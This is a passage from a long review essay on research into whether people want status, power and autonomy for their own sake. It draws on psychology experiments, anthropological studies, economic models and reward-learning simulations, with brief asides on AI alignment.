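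These people paid for rank, but they weren't earning respect as Anderson and colleagues define it. Wrecking a stranger's score doesn't make someone more useful to anybody, and a person who buys 20 points knows he didn't earn them. Charness and colleagues list several possible reasons for caring about rank, including self-image, public recognition and the joy of beating others. They also cite an experiment by Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh in which up to 40% of participants destroyed another person's money for no conventional reason, especially when they could hide it. Since a hidden act can't win admiration or fear, some people apparently like to come out ahead whether or not anyone knows, although spite would explain the destruction equally well.

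### Pride, the brain and testosterone

If people want status as an end, having it should feel good even when it leads to nothing more. Cheng, Tracy and Henrich (2010), in *Pride, personality, and the evolutionary foundations of human social status*, propose that pride moves people to seek status, makes gaining it pleasant and shows others that they have it. Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss (2019), in *Pride and shame*, similarly hypothesize that pride and shame together manage a person's status in every culture.

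Psychologists distinguish authentic pride, a feeling of accomplishment and confidence that usually follows effort, from hubristic pride, which is arrogant and conceited. Cheng and colleagues argue that authentic pride evolved to help people gain prestige, because it rewards them for developing skills that others value. In their account, hubristic pride helps people gain dominance, because a person who feels superior is more willing to intimidate others.

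They tested this with a questionnaire for 191 undergraduates, and then with university athletes, whose teammates rated them. In both studies people prone to authentic pride tended to have prestige, and people prone to hubristic pride tended to be dominant. Dominant people were also more narcissistic, aggressive and disagreeable, while prestigious people had higher self-esteem and were more agreeable and conscientious.

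This matters because Anderson and colleagues left dominance out. If some people feel a rush of superiority when others submit to them, they have a reason to dominate even when it gains them nothing. But the two studies measured lasting traits, so they can't show that submission causes the feeling. Cheng and colleagues allow that the influence could run both ways, since someone may become arrogant because bullying has worked for him. People are also proud of things they did as a means to something else, such as paying off a mortgage, so pride in dominating others doesn't show that they wanted dominance for its own sake.

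Brain imaging has a similar limitation. In *Processing of Social and Monetary Rewards in the Human Striatum* (2008), Izuma, Saito and Sadato scanned 19 people while they won money and while they learned that strangers had a good impression of them. Both activated the striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to rewards, and the activated areas overlapped. A good reputation therefore seems to be rewarding in itself at the moment people learn of it. But people have learned to value money because of what it buys, so the overlap can't show that they want reputation as an end.

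*Know Your Place* (Zink, Tong and colleagues, 2008) studied rank more directly. Participants in a brain scanner played a simple game for money and saw how they ranked against other players, who were simulated. Regions involved in attention and judgement were more active when participants saw a higher-ranked player. When ranks could change, regions that process emotion and other people's minds also responded. The brain responded about as strongly to results that affected a player's rank as to winning money. This is good evidence that people notice and care about rank even in a trivial game, but the brain would also respond strongly to rank if people had learned that it usually matters.

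Hormone experiments can at least show what causes a change in behaviour. Dreher, Dunne and colleagues (2016), in *Testosterone causes both prosocial and antisocial status-enhancing behaviors in human males*, injected 40 young men with either testosterone or a placebo. Another player then made the men offers on how to split some money. After accepting or rejecting an offer, they could pay to punish or reward that player. Men given testosterone punished more, and those with higher levels of the hormone were especially likely to punish unfair offers. The testosterone group also gave bigger rewards for generous offers.

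Testosterone also made the men more generous, so it doesn't only increase aggression. Dreher and colleagues infer that it promotes whatever behaviour raises status in the situation, which would help explain how one motive could lead to both dominance and prestige. But they didn't measure whether anyone gained status or wanted it. Testosterone might instead have strengthened the men's urge to reciprocate both good and bad treatment. Even if it increases the desire for status, men could want status for what it brings.

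### Wanting admiration, fear or leadership

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks many evolutionary psychologists look for innate motives at the wrong level. He argues in *Social status part 2/2* that people have no innate drive to lead, to be dominant or to imitate the successful. He proposes that they have two simpler drives, to feel liked or admired and to feel feared, and learn that satisfying these drives helps them to lead.

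Byrnes uses "leading" to mean getting one's own preferences satisfied when they conflict with someone else's. Everybody has an ordinary reason to want that. For example, the person who leads chooses the restaurant and gets the food he likes. People are also happy to follow when that serves them better. A tourist in a dangerous country lets an experienced guide decide where to go, because following the guide's preferences is more likely to get them both home safely.

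Byrnes uses the fear of falling to distinguish innate drives from learning. People keep away from cliff edges partly because they know a fall would hurt and partly because looking over the edge makes them anxious. Either kind of reason can be enough by itself. People don't play with loaded guns, though they have no innate fear of guns, and many people refuse to touch a large spider even when they know it is harmless. Applause in a card game is like the harmless spider, because people respond to it even though they know it makes no difference.

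Byrnes and Anderson and colleagues disagree less than it seems, since both accounts say that people want admiration for its own sake. But Byrnes groups admiration with liking, and the evidence that people sacrifice popularity for respect suggests that these are separate desires. However, he allows for people who enjoy being feared, which the review by Anderson and colleagues could not detect. His account also predicts that a much-admired person who never gets to decide anything should be fairly content. Someone who secretly controls a group that neither admires nor fears him should find little satisfaction in it beyond getting his way.

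The card game fits this account well, since the winners received admiration and no authority. The decoding experiment fits it less well, because the people who bought points or sabotaged strangers gained little admiration or fear from anyone. Byrnes could answer that they imagined how the others would see them. He says he hasn't yet worked out exactly what the two drives are or how the brain produces them. Without those details, his account can explain many different results after the fact.

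### Is the desire learned?

People may also learn to want status because it usually brings other rewards. A child who does well gets praise, treats and a say in what to play. After years of this, status may feel good even when nothing else comes with it. This can happen with money. People didn't evolve to like banknotes, but they are pleased to find one even before they have thought of anything to buy.

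People who learn to want status this way might want it for its own sake, or they might have a habit that fades once they have had time to notice that status no longer brings rewards. The card game lasted one play and the decoding task at most 20 minutes, which is too short to tell which.

Evidence that people everywhere want status doesn't settle whether they want it for its own sake. Status differences emerge in all human groups, and people with high status get more of what they want, so children everywhere could learn to want it. People do learn which qualities earn respect where they live. Carlos Torelli and his colleagues found that Americans who wanted their supervisor's respect tried to look competent, for example by displaying awards, while Latin Americans tried to look warm, for example by helping colleagues after hours. In another study, an experimenter's accomplice bumped into male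 students and insulted them. Students from the American South, where toughness earns more respect, reacted more angrily than northerners, and their testosterone rose more. These differences show that learning shapes how people pursue status, which would be true even if the desire for status were innate.

The experiments so far suggest that many people want recognition more than its immediate benefits can explain, but they don't show whether this desire is a habit or an evolved drive. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to follow people for whom status stopped bringing benefits long ago. The case that natural selection produced the desire depends on arguments about why it would have helped our ancestors.

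### How much people differ

Even if the desire for status is universal, its strength varies a great deal. Anderson and colleagues found that 88% of participants in a laboratory group wanted the highest or second-highest rank, but only 55% wanted to be at or near the top of real groups they belonged to, such as a workplace or sports team. Some of the others may still have cared about status, because in later experiments people chose a lower rank when they believed the group expected it of them. That is a good way to keep the group's approval, because groups tend to punish members who overestimate their own standing.

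Anderson and colleagues leave open why some people want status more than others. They mention testosterone, early experience and genes, and suggest that people with little chance of high status may protect themselves by wanting it less. Byrnes also thinks the drives to feel admired and to feel feared are each much stronger in some people than in others. Someone could have a strong desire to be admired and almost none to be feared.

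The desire for power over others seems to vary even more, since some people actively avoid power. Anderson and colleagues find this puzzling because power brings many of the same benefits as respect. Perhaps people approve more of those who seek respect, or perhaps respect lasts longer. The researchers also suggest that some people may turn to intimidation because they have failed to win respect. Such a person would act like someone who enjoys being feared, but would stop bullying if he could get the admiration he wanted.

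## Why would natural selection make status an end in itself?

Natural selection would have favoured a desire for status if people who had it tended to leave more descendants. Nobody can check this for prehistoric people, so anthropologists study more recent societies without modern medicine or widespread contraception. *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) combined 288 results from 46 studies of foragers, herders and farmers. Those studies measured men's status by their size and strength, hunting skill, wealth or political influence, and measured reproductive success in several ways, including how many wives a man had and how many of his children survived.

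### The payoff in children

Men with higher status tended to have more reproductive success. The average correlation was 0.19 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.31), so status accounted for only about 4% of the variation in that success. But even a small advantage can spread an inherited trait if it lasts for enough generations.

Other male primates gain much more from rank than men do. Von Rueden and Jaeggi report a correlation of about 0.66 between rank and mating success in these primates (0.80 on the transformed scale they used). They suggest that humans benefit less from status because people depend on each other for food, gang up on domineering men and have more say in whom they mate with. Among humans, status was more strongly correlated with the number of surviving children in societies where some men had several wives (0.30) than in monogamous ones (0.19).

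Von Rueden and Jaeggi found that status had nearly the same average correlation with reproductive success among foragers (0.18) as among people who tended gardens (0.17) or ploughed fields (0.18), even though many nomadic foragers are fairly egalitarian. The correlation was 0.29 among herders, but this figure rests on only 15 results and the difference was not significant. The forager result matters because humans lived by foraging for most of their history. If status had helped people reproduce only once some could own land and herds, a desire for it would have had only about 10,000 years to spread.

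These correlations don't show that status caused the extra children. A strong man may have more children because he is healthy, whether or not anyone defers to him. Of the four measures, only political influence is close to status itself, but it predicted reproductive success about as well as the other three. Today's foragers may also be more egalitarian than prehistoric ones, since many now live on poor land. And the analysis covers only men. *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project*, a review of research on a small-scale society in Bolivia, describes women's competition for status as less overt but equally important.

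Among Tsimane men, dominance and prestige both seem to increase reproduction. Von Rueden, Gurven and Kaplan (2011), in *Why Do Men Seek Status?*, found that men who were likely to win a fight had more children within marriage than other men their age. So did men with influence in the community, and fewer of their children died. Both kinds of men got support from allies and deference from competitors. Influential men also married women who had started having children younger, which was probably the main way status increased their reproduction.

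Anyone who gained status would get all these advantages, even if they wanted it only because they had worked out that it would help them have children. To explain why people would want status for its own sake, evolutionary theorists have to show that working this out was too difficult or too slow.

### Too few children to learn from

The economist Arthur Robson (2001) explains in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* that people want things besides children because nobody has enough children to learn which choices lead to more of them. Suppose a man would have three children on average if he settled in one valley and two in another. Even if he could live both lives and compare them, he would often choose wrongly. If births came at random, he would have more children in the worse valley about a quarter of the time, and the same number in both about a sixth of the time.

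He can judge the valleys much sooner by how well he eats, because he has thousands of meals to go by. He doesn't have to find out for himself that food leads to children. Ancestors who liked eating left more descendants than those who didn't, so he inherits a liking for food that reflects what happened to many people.

Robson compares this with the chess computer Deep Blue. It could not calculate every line of play to checkmate, so it looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions by which pieces were left and how they were placed. Programmers can set such scores by analysing many complete games. A queen is worth having only because it helps to win, but a program that can look only a few moves ahead plays better if it treats the queen as valuable in itself.

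Natural selection could instead have given people fixed responses, such as always choosing meat over berries. But an animal that might face any two of 100 foods would need 4,950 rules, one for each pair. If it likes each food to some degree, it needs only 100 likings and can choose whichever food it likes more. Likings also let an animal cope with situations its ancestors never faced. For example, someone who wants food can learn to fish or to use a supermarket.

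Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. They treat evolution as if it were an employer who chooses what an employee will want. The employer knows facts that have held for many generations, such as that fatty food provides vital energy. The employee knows local facts, such as where the game is today. If the employee knew everything, he could simply want as many healthy children as possible and choose accordingly. But he isn't born knowing the employer's facts, so in the simplest arrangement that works, his utility is

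y + α(x, s),

where y is his number of children, adjusted for their quality, x is what he does, and s stands for the long-standing facts. The second term, α, makes him like or dislike an action beyond any effect he expects it to have on his children. It corrects for his ignorance, and it has more influence when the long-standing facts are more reliable than what he can find out for himself. It also makes him willing to give up some expected children for better food. Like the taste for sweetness, this liking is a terminal motive.

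### Does the argument reach status?

Rayo and Robson include prestige among the things people want for their own sake. Robson had earlier suggested that people might have evolved to care about status because it is an indirect but informative sign of reproductive success. This would help explain the appeal of luxuries, which didn't exist when human desires evolved but may bring status.

Status fits the argument well in one respect, because many of its benefits take years to arrive. Von Rueden and Jaeggi note that high-status people get help during famine, illness and conflict, and that a father's allies can help his grown children gain status. A young man could easily fail to foresee these benefits.

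But status can bring other benefits, such as cooperation and sexual partners, while a man is still young, and he could learn to seek it for those. Robson's argument shows why people want some things other than children, but it doesn't show that status is one of them.

Economists have also explained concern for status without assuming that people desire it for its own sake. Harold Cole, George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite modelled a society in which people have ordinary selfish preferences but relative wealth affects whom they can marry. Everyone then tries to be richer than others as a means of marrying well. Postlewaite recommended modelling status this way even though he didn't doubt that humans might have evolved to care about status itself.

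Natural selection might instead have favoured a desire for status because of how other people respond to it. Robson describes a model by Chaim Fershtman and Yoram Weiss in which people can see who cares about status and adjust their own behaviour in ways that leave those who care better off. Omohundro's agent gained in much the same way from its visible desire to retaliate. The advantage depends on other people knowing about the desire, and it would have to outweigh the penalty people impose on those who seem to want status too much.

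Robson thought an evolved concern for status "eminently plausible", but in 2001 he judged that nobody had yet given a definitive account of it.

### An agent that does better if it dislikes thirst

Computer simulations can test part of Robson's reasoning, because a researcher can change what an agent wants and see how well it does. Singh, Lewis and Barto did this in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009) using reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by making its actions more or less likely according to a numerical reward. They kept the reward separate from fitness, the score they gave the agent's whole life.

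The agent lives on a grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms by walls with gaps in them. Food stays in one corner and water in another throughout each simulated life, but the corners change from one life to the next. Eating stops the agent's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds one point to its fitness. Drinking adds no points, but a thirsty agent can't eat. After a drink, it has a one-in-ten chance at each step of becoming thirsty again, so it has to keep going back to the water.

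Singh and colleagues let the reward depend only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. They tried 3,240 combinations of rewards, and for each one they averaged the agent's fitness over many lives of 75,000 steps. The best combination was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, the reward is 0.04 lower when the agent is thirsty as well as hungry, although thirst itself doesn't reduce fitness. Every combination that did better than the best one based on fitness alone had a penalty of this kind. When the penalty was too large, the agent avoided thirst but didn't eat often enough.

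The penalty helps because the agent has a lot to learn in a limited lifetime. An agent rewarded only for food has to discover that going to the water leads to a reward many steps later, when it next eats. An agent penalized for thirst benefits as soon as it drinks. With unlimited experience, the same learning method would also find the best behavior from the food reward alone.

In a longer article, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, stated the idea generally. If R is the set of rewards that an agent could have, the best one is

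r* = the r in R that maximises E[F(h)],

where h is everything that happens to an agent that learns from reward r in a randomly chosen environment, F(h) is its fitness, and E is the average over environments and lives. Since R includes rewards that simply copy fitness, the best reward can never do worse than those. The simulations add that it can do better, and that it does so by rewarding something useful in every environment.

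In another of their environments, an agent got food by opening boxes and eating the food before it escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's life. The best of 54,000 reward combinations penalized a hungry agent less while a box was half open, so the agent spent those steps opening empty boxes. When food appeared, it had already learned to open boxes, whereas an agent rewarded only for eating still had to learn. The successful agent's motive passes the removal test for a terminal motive, because the agent opened boxes even when they were empty.

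Status could be like the water. Esteem doesn't feed anyone, but in nearly every society it makes food, mates and help easier to get. How people earn it varies, as the location of the water did. Natural selection could therefore have produced a desire for esteem, with each person learning what earns it locally. That would fit the earlier evidence that people seek respect differently in different cultures.

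The simulations show only that this could happen. The agents lived alone, so they had no rank to gain, and they learned by trial and error, whereas humans can also explain things to each other. A child whose parents tell her that a good reputation will be useful has less need of an innate desire for one. Singh and colleagues also found the best rewards by trying every combination on a list, which isn't how evolution works. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) describes a later simulation without a central search, in which agents inherit slightly altered rewards from their parents and die of hunger or old age. AI developers also choose what to reward, so training might make an AI want something as an end that was useful only as a means.

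Psychologists faced a similar question about curiosity. Singh and colleagues cite two kinds of evidence against some psychologists' view that animals learn to enjoy exploring because it leads to food and other basic rewards. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned the connection. Exploring also stays rewarding when it no longer leads to basic rewards, whereas learned rewards usually lose their appeal. The experiments on status were too short to show whether the desire for status lasts in the same way.

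### Did the desire for status keep its target?

Modern life has separated some desires from the reproductive benefits that explain them. Natural selection favoured whatever led to more descendants, and humans evolved a desire for sex, which contraception now lets them satisfy without having children. Writers on AI alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their designers intend, often treat this as a warning.

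Eli Tyre argued in *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* that the desire for status has fared much better. People still recognise status and pursue it, whether it comes from money, technical skill or military success. Some spend decades pursuing it in careers their ancestors couldn't have imagined. Tyre guessed that an intuitive grasp of status either helped our ancestors reproduce more than an understanding of reproductive fitness would have, or was easier for genes to produce.

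Tyre's comparison of status with sex is uneven, because he judges the desire for sex by whether it still leads to children but the desire for status by whether it still leads to status. People who use contraception still want sex and still have it, so the desire for sex also still leads to what people want. If the test is whether they lead to children, both desires have drifted. Von Rueden and Jaeggi cite studies of modern industrial societies in which richer men have only modestly more children, mostly because poorer men are more likely to have none.

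Tyre himself raised another problem, which is that people may be using the word "status" for whichever parts of the ancient desire happened to survive. The desire would then seem to have kept its target whatever had happened. One reviewer of the post similarly said he had learned that grooming is a mark of status in some other primate species, but this didn't make him want to be groomed. Humans want the human kind of status, and if they had evolved slightly different desires, they would have called something else status.

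Tyre later called his post "badly written" and defended a narrower claim. He agreed that evolution had failed to make people want reproductive success itself. But some writers had argued that evolution could only make people want things close to what they see, hear or feel, such as sweet tastes or attractive bodies. Tyre thought status was a counterexample. A man may find a woman just as attractive after learning that she is infertile, because he responds to her appearance. Tyre couldn't think of a similar set of sights and sounds that people want in place of status. People even seek prestige on internet forums, where they never see each other's faces.

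Another commenter replied that most people have a loose collection of motives related to status, and that nobody has defined status precisely enough to check whether people aim at it. The ability to plan for years towards a goal doesn't settle this, since people also plan for years to have children.

Byrnes explained the internet forums differently. In his account, people first satisfy the drive to feel liked or admired face to face, and the drive then carries over to situations that seem similar, including online conversations. If he is right, people can pursue status in new settings without an innate concept of it, but they could also come to pursue something other than status. Byrnes suggests that they might become addicted to digital companions that flatter them, which would make them feel admired without giving them any status among other people.

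## Do people want power over others, or the freedom that power brings?

Someone who applies to run a company may want influence, which comes from giving orders, or autonomy, which comes from no longer taking them. The application would look the same either way. A person could want either one without caring about admiration, so experiments on status can't show which of them makes power attractive.

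### Nine studies of influence and autonomy

In 2016 the psychologists Joris Lammers, Janka Stoker, Floor Rink and Adam Galinsky tried to separate the desire for power over others from the desire for the freedom it brings, in nine studies with people from Europe, the United States and India. In two of these studies, 205 people in the United States and 181 in India each recalled one of four kinds of event: a time when they controlled others, had no control over others, were controlled by somebody, or were controlled by nobody. They then rated how much influence and how much autonomy they had felt.

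Lammers and his co-authors measured people's sense of autonomy and of influence and tested which of them accounted statistically for the desire for power. They also changed autonomy or influence directly and observed the effect on that desire. People who experienced power as autonomy wanted more of it, while experiencing it as influence made no such difference. Gaining autonomy reduced the desire for power, but gaining influence did not. The researchers concluded that people want power to control their own fate rather than to be master over others.

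People wanted less power once they had the freedom it brings, which is good evidence that many want power as a means. Gaining influence did not reduce their desire for power, and this is harder to interpret. Perhaps the participants never wanted influence, or perhaps a little influence left them wanting more. People may also be reluctant to admit that they enjoy controlling others, since wanting freedom sounds much more respectable. In one of the experiments in *Exploring Negative Beliefs About Power*, 397 online participants imagined either powerful or powerless people and rated how typical lying, cheating and other immoral behaviour was of them. The average was 4.74 out of 7 for the powerful and 3.61 for the powerless.

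Earlier research by an overlapping team supports the same conclusion as the nine studies. In *Power and Choice*, Inesi, Botti and colleagues (2011) proposed that power and choice both give people a sense of personal control, so one can substitute for the other. According to a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, people who lacked power wanted more choice, and people who had abundant choice strove less for power. Choosing from a long menu gives a person no influence over others, so a desire for influence would not explain these results.

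Researchers have also disputed how differently influence and autonomy affect people. Mayiwar and Lai (2019), in *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"*, repeated an experiment by Lammers, using 295 people instead of 113. The original had found that influence and autonomy had opposite effects on stereotyping but similar effects on people's readiness to act. Mayiwar and Lai partly reproduced the result on stereotyping but not the one on readiness to act. In *Social and Personal Power*, the original team replied that the new results largely supported their own, and attributed the weaker effect on stereotyping to an unreliable measure. Neither experiment tested the desire for power, so the dispute does not affect the conclusion of the nine studies.

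### Does influence bring freedom?

People may want influence because they expect it to make them free. In *Does Influence Beget Autonomy?*, Leach, Weick and Lammers (2017) tested whether it does, and expected that it would. They asked 298 students at a European university to spend seven minutes describing either an event of one of the four kinds or their last grocery trip, and then to rate their influence and autonomy in it. They combined these answers with those of 498 people from earlier studies.

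People felt less free during events in which they had controlled others than during events in which nobody had controlled them, by 0.70 standard deviations. They felt hardly any freer than during events in which they had no control over others (a difference of 0.15, with a 95% interval from −0.47 to 0.77), and about as free as when shopping for groceries. These intervals are wide enough to allow for a moderate benefit. People felt much freer when controlling others than when under someone's control, by 1.41 standard deviations. So influence may free people from someone else's control without making them any freer than on an ordinary day.

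Similarly, in a survey of 266 undergraduates, those who said they could get others to do what they wanted also tended to say they controlled their own lives. The correlation was only 0.21, however, and the link was generally stronger among people with little power. A junior employee whose boss decides everything might therefore gain a lot of freedom from a small promotion, while a department head might gain none from a bigger one.

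Leach and colleagues suggest that influence brings responsibilities and scrutiny. A manager has to look after subordinates, answer to superiors and be evaluated. The last of their nine studies gave some sign that people at the very top of organisations do gain autonomy, perhaps because nobody is above them. Most people picture the powerful as free. In the experiment on immorality, participants rated the autonomy of powerful people at 5.77 out of 7 and that of powerless people at 2.76. Leach and colleagues think tyrants and rich bankers may come to mind more easily than managers with many duties.

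This evidence is limited because people recalled events of their own choosing, most of the new participants were young women, and the results varied considerably between samples. But if Leach and colleagues are right, many people seek power to get something it won't give them. Their motive is still instrumental, since it depends on what they believe power will bring. Researchers could test this by following people into middle management. Those who wanted freedom should lose interest in further promotion once they find out what the job is like, while those who enjoy directing others should not.

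### Power as a way to meet needs

The social psychologist Felicia Pratto and her co-authors approach the question from the other end and ask why power matters to everybody, including people with no ambition. Pratto, Lee and colleagues, in *Power Basis Theory*, define power as the means to meet survival needs or to create deficits in them. Each need has its own form of power:

| Need | Form of power |
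|---|---|
| A healthy body and mind | Ability to harm, or to give pain or pleasure |
| Food, water and shelter | Control of resources |
| Dealing competently with one's surroundings | Knowledge |
| Care from other people | Commitments from others |
| Respect and acceptance in a community | Legitimacy |
| Reproduction | Sexual attractiveness |

In this theory, people sense when a need is becoming urgent, as they feel hunger when they need food. The sensation motivates them to act until they have met the need. Because everyone has the same needs, anyone can predict what others will want and use that to influence them. A farmer with a full barn can feed himself, and in a famine he can also use the food to obtain labour, loyalty or care from his neighbours. Being able to convert one form of power into another helps explain why people compete for forms they don't currently need.

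The theory implies that people's desire for power should subside when they are secure, but it often doesn't. Pratto and colleagues answer that motivation doesn't always match need. People are oversensitive to possible losses, and they judge how much they need by comparing themselves with their neighbours, so a wealthy person surrounded by wealthier ones may keep acquiring things indefinitely. The researchers treat such desires as malfunctions of a system that normally works.

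However, a desire that continues when it no longer serves a need may be a terminal motive by the removal test, whatever its origin. We can't use the theory to estimate how common such desires are, because it defines power as a means. It also doesn't include autonomy among the basic needs. If the participants in the nine studies wanted autonomy, Pratto and colleagues would have to explain it through one of the needs they list, such as avoiding harm or dealing competently with the world.

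### The price of making a decision

Economists avoid some of the problems with questionnaires by watching what people give up. In 2013 Ernst Fehr, Holger Herz and Tom Wilkening published an experiment on decision rights, which determine who chooses a course of action. Björn Bartling, Fehr and Herz published another in 2014. These and later experiments found that people value the right to decide even when it doesn't raise their earnings.

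Choices can reveal such a value. Suppose a manager can choose a project herself or let her deputy choose. She earns £20 if she keeps the decision, and the deputy's pay is the same whoever decides. An experimenter asks whether she would hand over the decision if she then earned £21, £22 or £23. If she cares only about money, she hands it over at £21. If she refuses at £21 and £22 but agrees at £23, she would give up £2 to keep the decision but not £3, so the right itself is worth between £2 and £3 to her.

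Real projects can fail, and someone who dislikes risk may prefer a certain £20 to a gamble that pays £23 on average. The experimenter must therefore also find out how much she values each gamble without the right to decide. Her motive also depends on her beliefs. If she wrongly thinks she picks better projects than her deputy, she is keeping the right to decide because she expects to earn more, and her motive is instrumental.

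Even a careful measurement of how much people value decision rights doesn't show whether they want influence over others or autonomy for themselves. The manager's decision affects both her own earnings and her deputy's, and she may care only about controlling her own.

### Paying to decide for other people

Pikulina and Tergiman (2020), in *Preferences for Power*, therefore designed a game in which power brought no benefit to the person who held it. A player could pay a fee to set another player's earnings anywhere between $0 and $16.30. The researchers varied the fee from round to round to see how much players would pay. A substantial fraction accepted lower earnings for this power. Pikulina and Tergiman report that concern for the other player's income, confusion and a wish to signal intentions could not explain the result. People valued the power more when they determined the outcome directly,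 and how much they valued it also depended on their discretion and their relationship with the other person.

In *Who wants Power?*, Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025) point out that players in that game always had some influence over others and were paying for more. They wanted to know whether people value influence over others at all, and whether people would pay for it even when they didn't care about the outcome. They recruited 1,800 people online, 300 each from Britain, Germany, Mexico, Poland, Portugal and the United States.

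Each participant first made ten choices about how to divide points between two strangers. One option always gave both strangers 2,000 points. The other gave 3,000 to one and a smaller or larger amount to the other, and a computer adjusted this amount until it found the point at which the participant had no preference. Suppose someone chooses the equal division when the second stranger would otherwise get fewer than 1,400 points and the unequal one when he would get more. Gomez-Martinez and Herz describe such preferences with the formula

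u = x₁ + x₂ − γ|x₁ − x₂|,

where x₁ and x₂ are the strangers' points and γ is how strongly the participant dislikes inequality. In this example γ is 0.25, because 2,000 + 2,000 and 3,000 + 1,400 − 0.25 × 1,600 both come to 4,000.

The participant then saw the same two options, this time affecting two new strangers. She could choose herself or leave the choice to another person. Deciding herself sometimes cost points and sometimes earned a bonus. She liked both options equally, so if she cared only about outcomes, she had no reason to pay to decide. If she paid 60 of her own 2,000 points to decide but refused to pay 80, deciding was worth between 60 and 80 points to her. She acted in private, so she could not gain status by deciding, and her own income did not depend on which option anyone chose.

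Of the 1,514 people for whom this method worked, 41.4% would pay to decide, 39.8% put no value on it, and 18.8% would pay to avoid it. Those who wanted to decide would give up 8.2% of their points on average, or about 14 pence. The average across everyone was 2.5%, or about 4 pence. Men and women did not differ. People who paid more to decide cared less about equality and had more favourable views of strong leaders and army rule. They also scored higher on social dominance orientation, a questionnaire measure of support for hierarchy between groups.

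If the first stage wrongly identified two options as equally appealing to a participant, she might pay to get the one she preferred. Two-thirds of the participants made fully consistent choices in that stage, so this is unlikely to explain the whole result. Gomez-Martinez and Herz acknowledge that their experiment can't compare the strength of this motive with the desire for what power brings. Participants paid only a few pence, but they also got very little power in return.

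Gidseg (2025), in *The Allures of Power*, let people choose how much power to buy. Two players started with $12.30 each, and one of them could spend up to $2 on the ability to change the other's earnings. The more she spent, the larger the change she could make. For example, if each dollar bought a change of up to $3 in either direction, a player who spent $1 could set her partner's earnings anywhere from $9.30 to $15.30. A player who wanted her partner to have exactly $13.80 needed to spend only 50 cents, so if she spent $1, she must have wanted the extra options for some reason other than reaching that amount.

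Players often bought more power than they used. In a separate task where they chose directly between pairs of outcomes, they tended to prefer the outcome of buying no power to the one they had paid for. Many spent just as much when they could change only their partner's points, which had no cash value. Spending was the same whether or not a player was sure that her decision counted, and whether or not her partner would learn about it. Gidseg concludes that people liked discretion, meaning the range of things they could do to somebody else's outcome. Someone who wanted recognition, like Weber's vain politician, would have spent more when the partner was going to find out.

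Gidseg sorted the players by what they did with their power:

- Capricious players, 37% of the total, raised their partner's earnings at least once and lowered them at least once.
- Benevolent players, 28%, bought power more than once and never lowered their partner's earnings.
- Selfish players, 24%, bought power once at most.
- Malevolent players, 10%, bought power more than once and never raised their partner's earnings.

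The capricious players also bought the most power that they didn't use. In 1938 the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that people who want power as a means start with a goal, while people who want it for its own sake pick whichever goal they are most likely to achieve. The capricious players resemble the second group, since they paid for control without a settled idea of what to do with it. But wanting power for its own sake did not make people cruel. The benevolent players paid as much to control worthless points as to control money, so they too seem to have been paying for the discretion itself.

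It is less certain that people in these experiments were paying for power over others. Most people would probably rather press a button than watch someone else press it, especially if they are bored in a laboratory. Wanting to make the choice oneself is closer to wanting autonomy than influence, and it could explain why some would pay to change points that nobody could spend. An experimenter could test this by charging people to choose something that affects no one, such as the colour of the screen. Pikulina and Tergiman found that the value people place on power depends on the relationship between the players, which suggests that the other person does matter.

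The economists and Lammers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The economists deliberately removed autonomy over one's own earnings to detect a weak desire for influence that the desire for autonomy would have hidden in ordinary life. In a real career both are at stake, and the desire for autonomy may be much stronger. The nine studies also describe the average person. A minority could strongly desire influence without changing that average much, and such people are presumably more likely than others to seek high office.

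### Dominance, prestige and leadership

This question is hard to answer partly because "the desire for power" may cover several desires. In *The dominance, prestige, and leadership account of social power motives*, Suessenbach, Loughnan and colleagues (2019) argued that researchers had reached inconsistent results because they measured different mixtures of these desires. Suessenbach's team wrote separate questionnaires for the desires for dominance, prestige and leadership.

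The questionnaires measured the three motives reliably and separately. All three were strongly related to a general desire for power. Together they explained more than 80% of the variation in people's scores on two established power scales, according to a summary from LMU Munich. Two people could therefore get the same score on one of those scales even though one wants to be feared and the other wants to be in charge. People with a strong dominance motive reported more anger and verbal aggression.

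These results fit the distinction between being feared and being admired, but they provide little evidence about which desires are innate. Steven Byrnes, who denies that people have an innate drive to lead, could accept that adults have a separate desire for leadership, because people who have learned to want it will say so on a questionnaire. Questionnaire answers also can't show whether someone wants dominance for its own sake or for what it prevents.

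Research on cynical people suggests that people sometimes want power for the freedom it brings. *Cynical people desire power but rarely acquire it* (Stavrova, 2023) reports that people who think badly of human nature want power more than others do, and that they want it more to avoid exploitation than to exploit anyone. They score higher on the dominance motive but not on the motives for prestige or leadership. A person who expects others to take advantage of him may thus try to frighten them into leaving him alone. He looks like someone who enjoys power over others, but he wants it to protect himself. This strategy doesn't seem to gain cynics power at work. Among about 9,000 employees, they were less likely to reach a leadership position over periods of up to ten years.

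### Is autonomy an end in itself?

People who want power because it makes them free want it as a means, but they may want the freedom for its own sake. Suppose an employee wants a promotion so that nobody can tell her when to work, and her boss offers to set exactly the hours she would have chosen. She wanted the hours if the offer makes her stop caring about the promotion. But if she still minds that he could change them, she wants autonomy, either for its own sake or to protect herself in case he does.

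The experiments on decision rights offer some support for a terminal desire for control, because people kept control over their own outcomes without earning more from it. Gidseg mentions two explanations researchers have given. People may value autonomy, which would be a terminal motive, or they may have an illusion of control and expect better outcomes when they choose for themselves, which would not be.

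Many psychologists go further and count autonomy among the basic human needs. *Leadership as a determinant of need fulfillment* lists seven major theories of motivation that include it, though under different names. Van Assche (2018) calls it "the most debated need". Part of the case for counting it as a basic need is that people feel better when they have autonomy and worse when others take it away. The same kind of evidence did not show that people want status as an end, and it has the same weakness here. Someone who can run her own life will usually get more of what she wants, so she might be happier even if she didn't value autonomy in itself.

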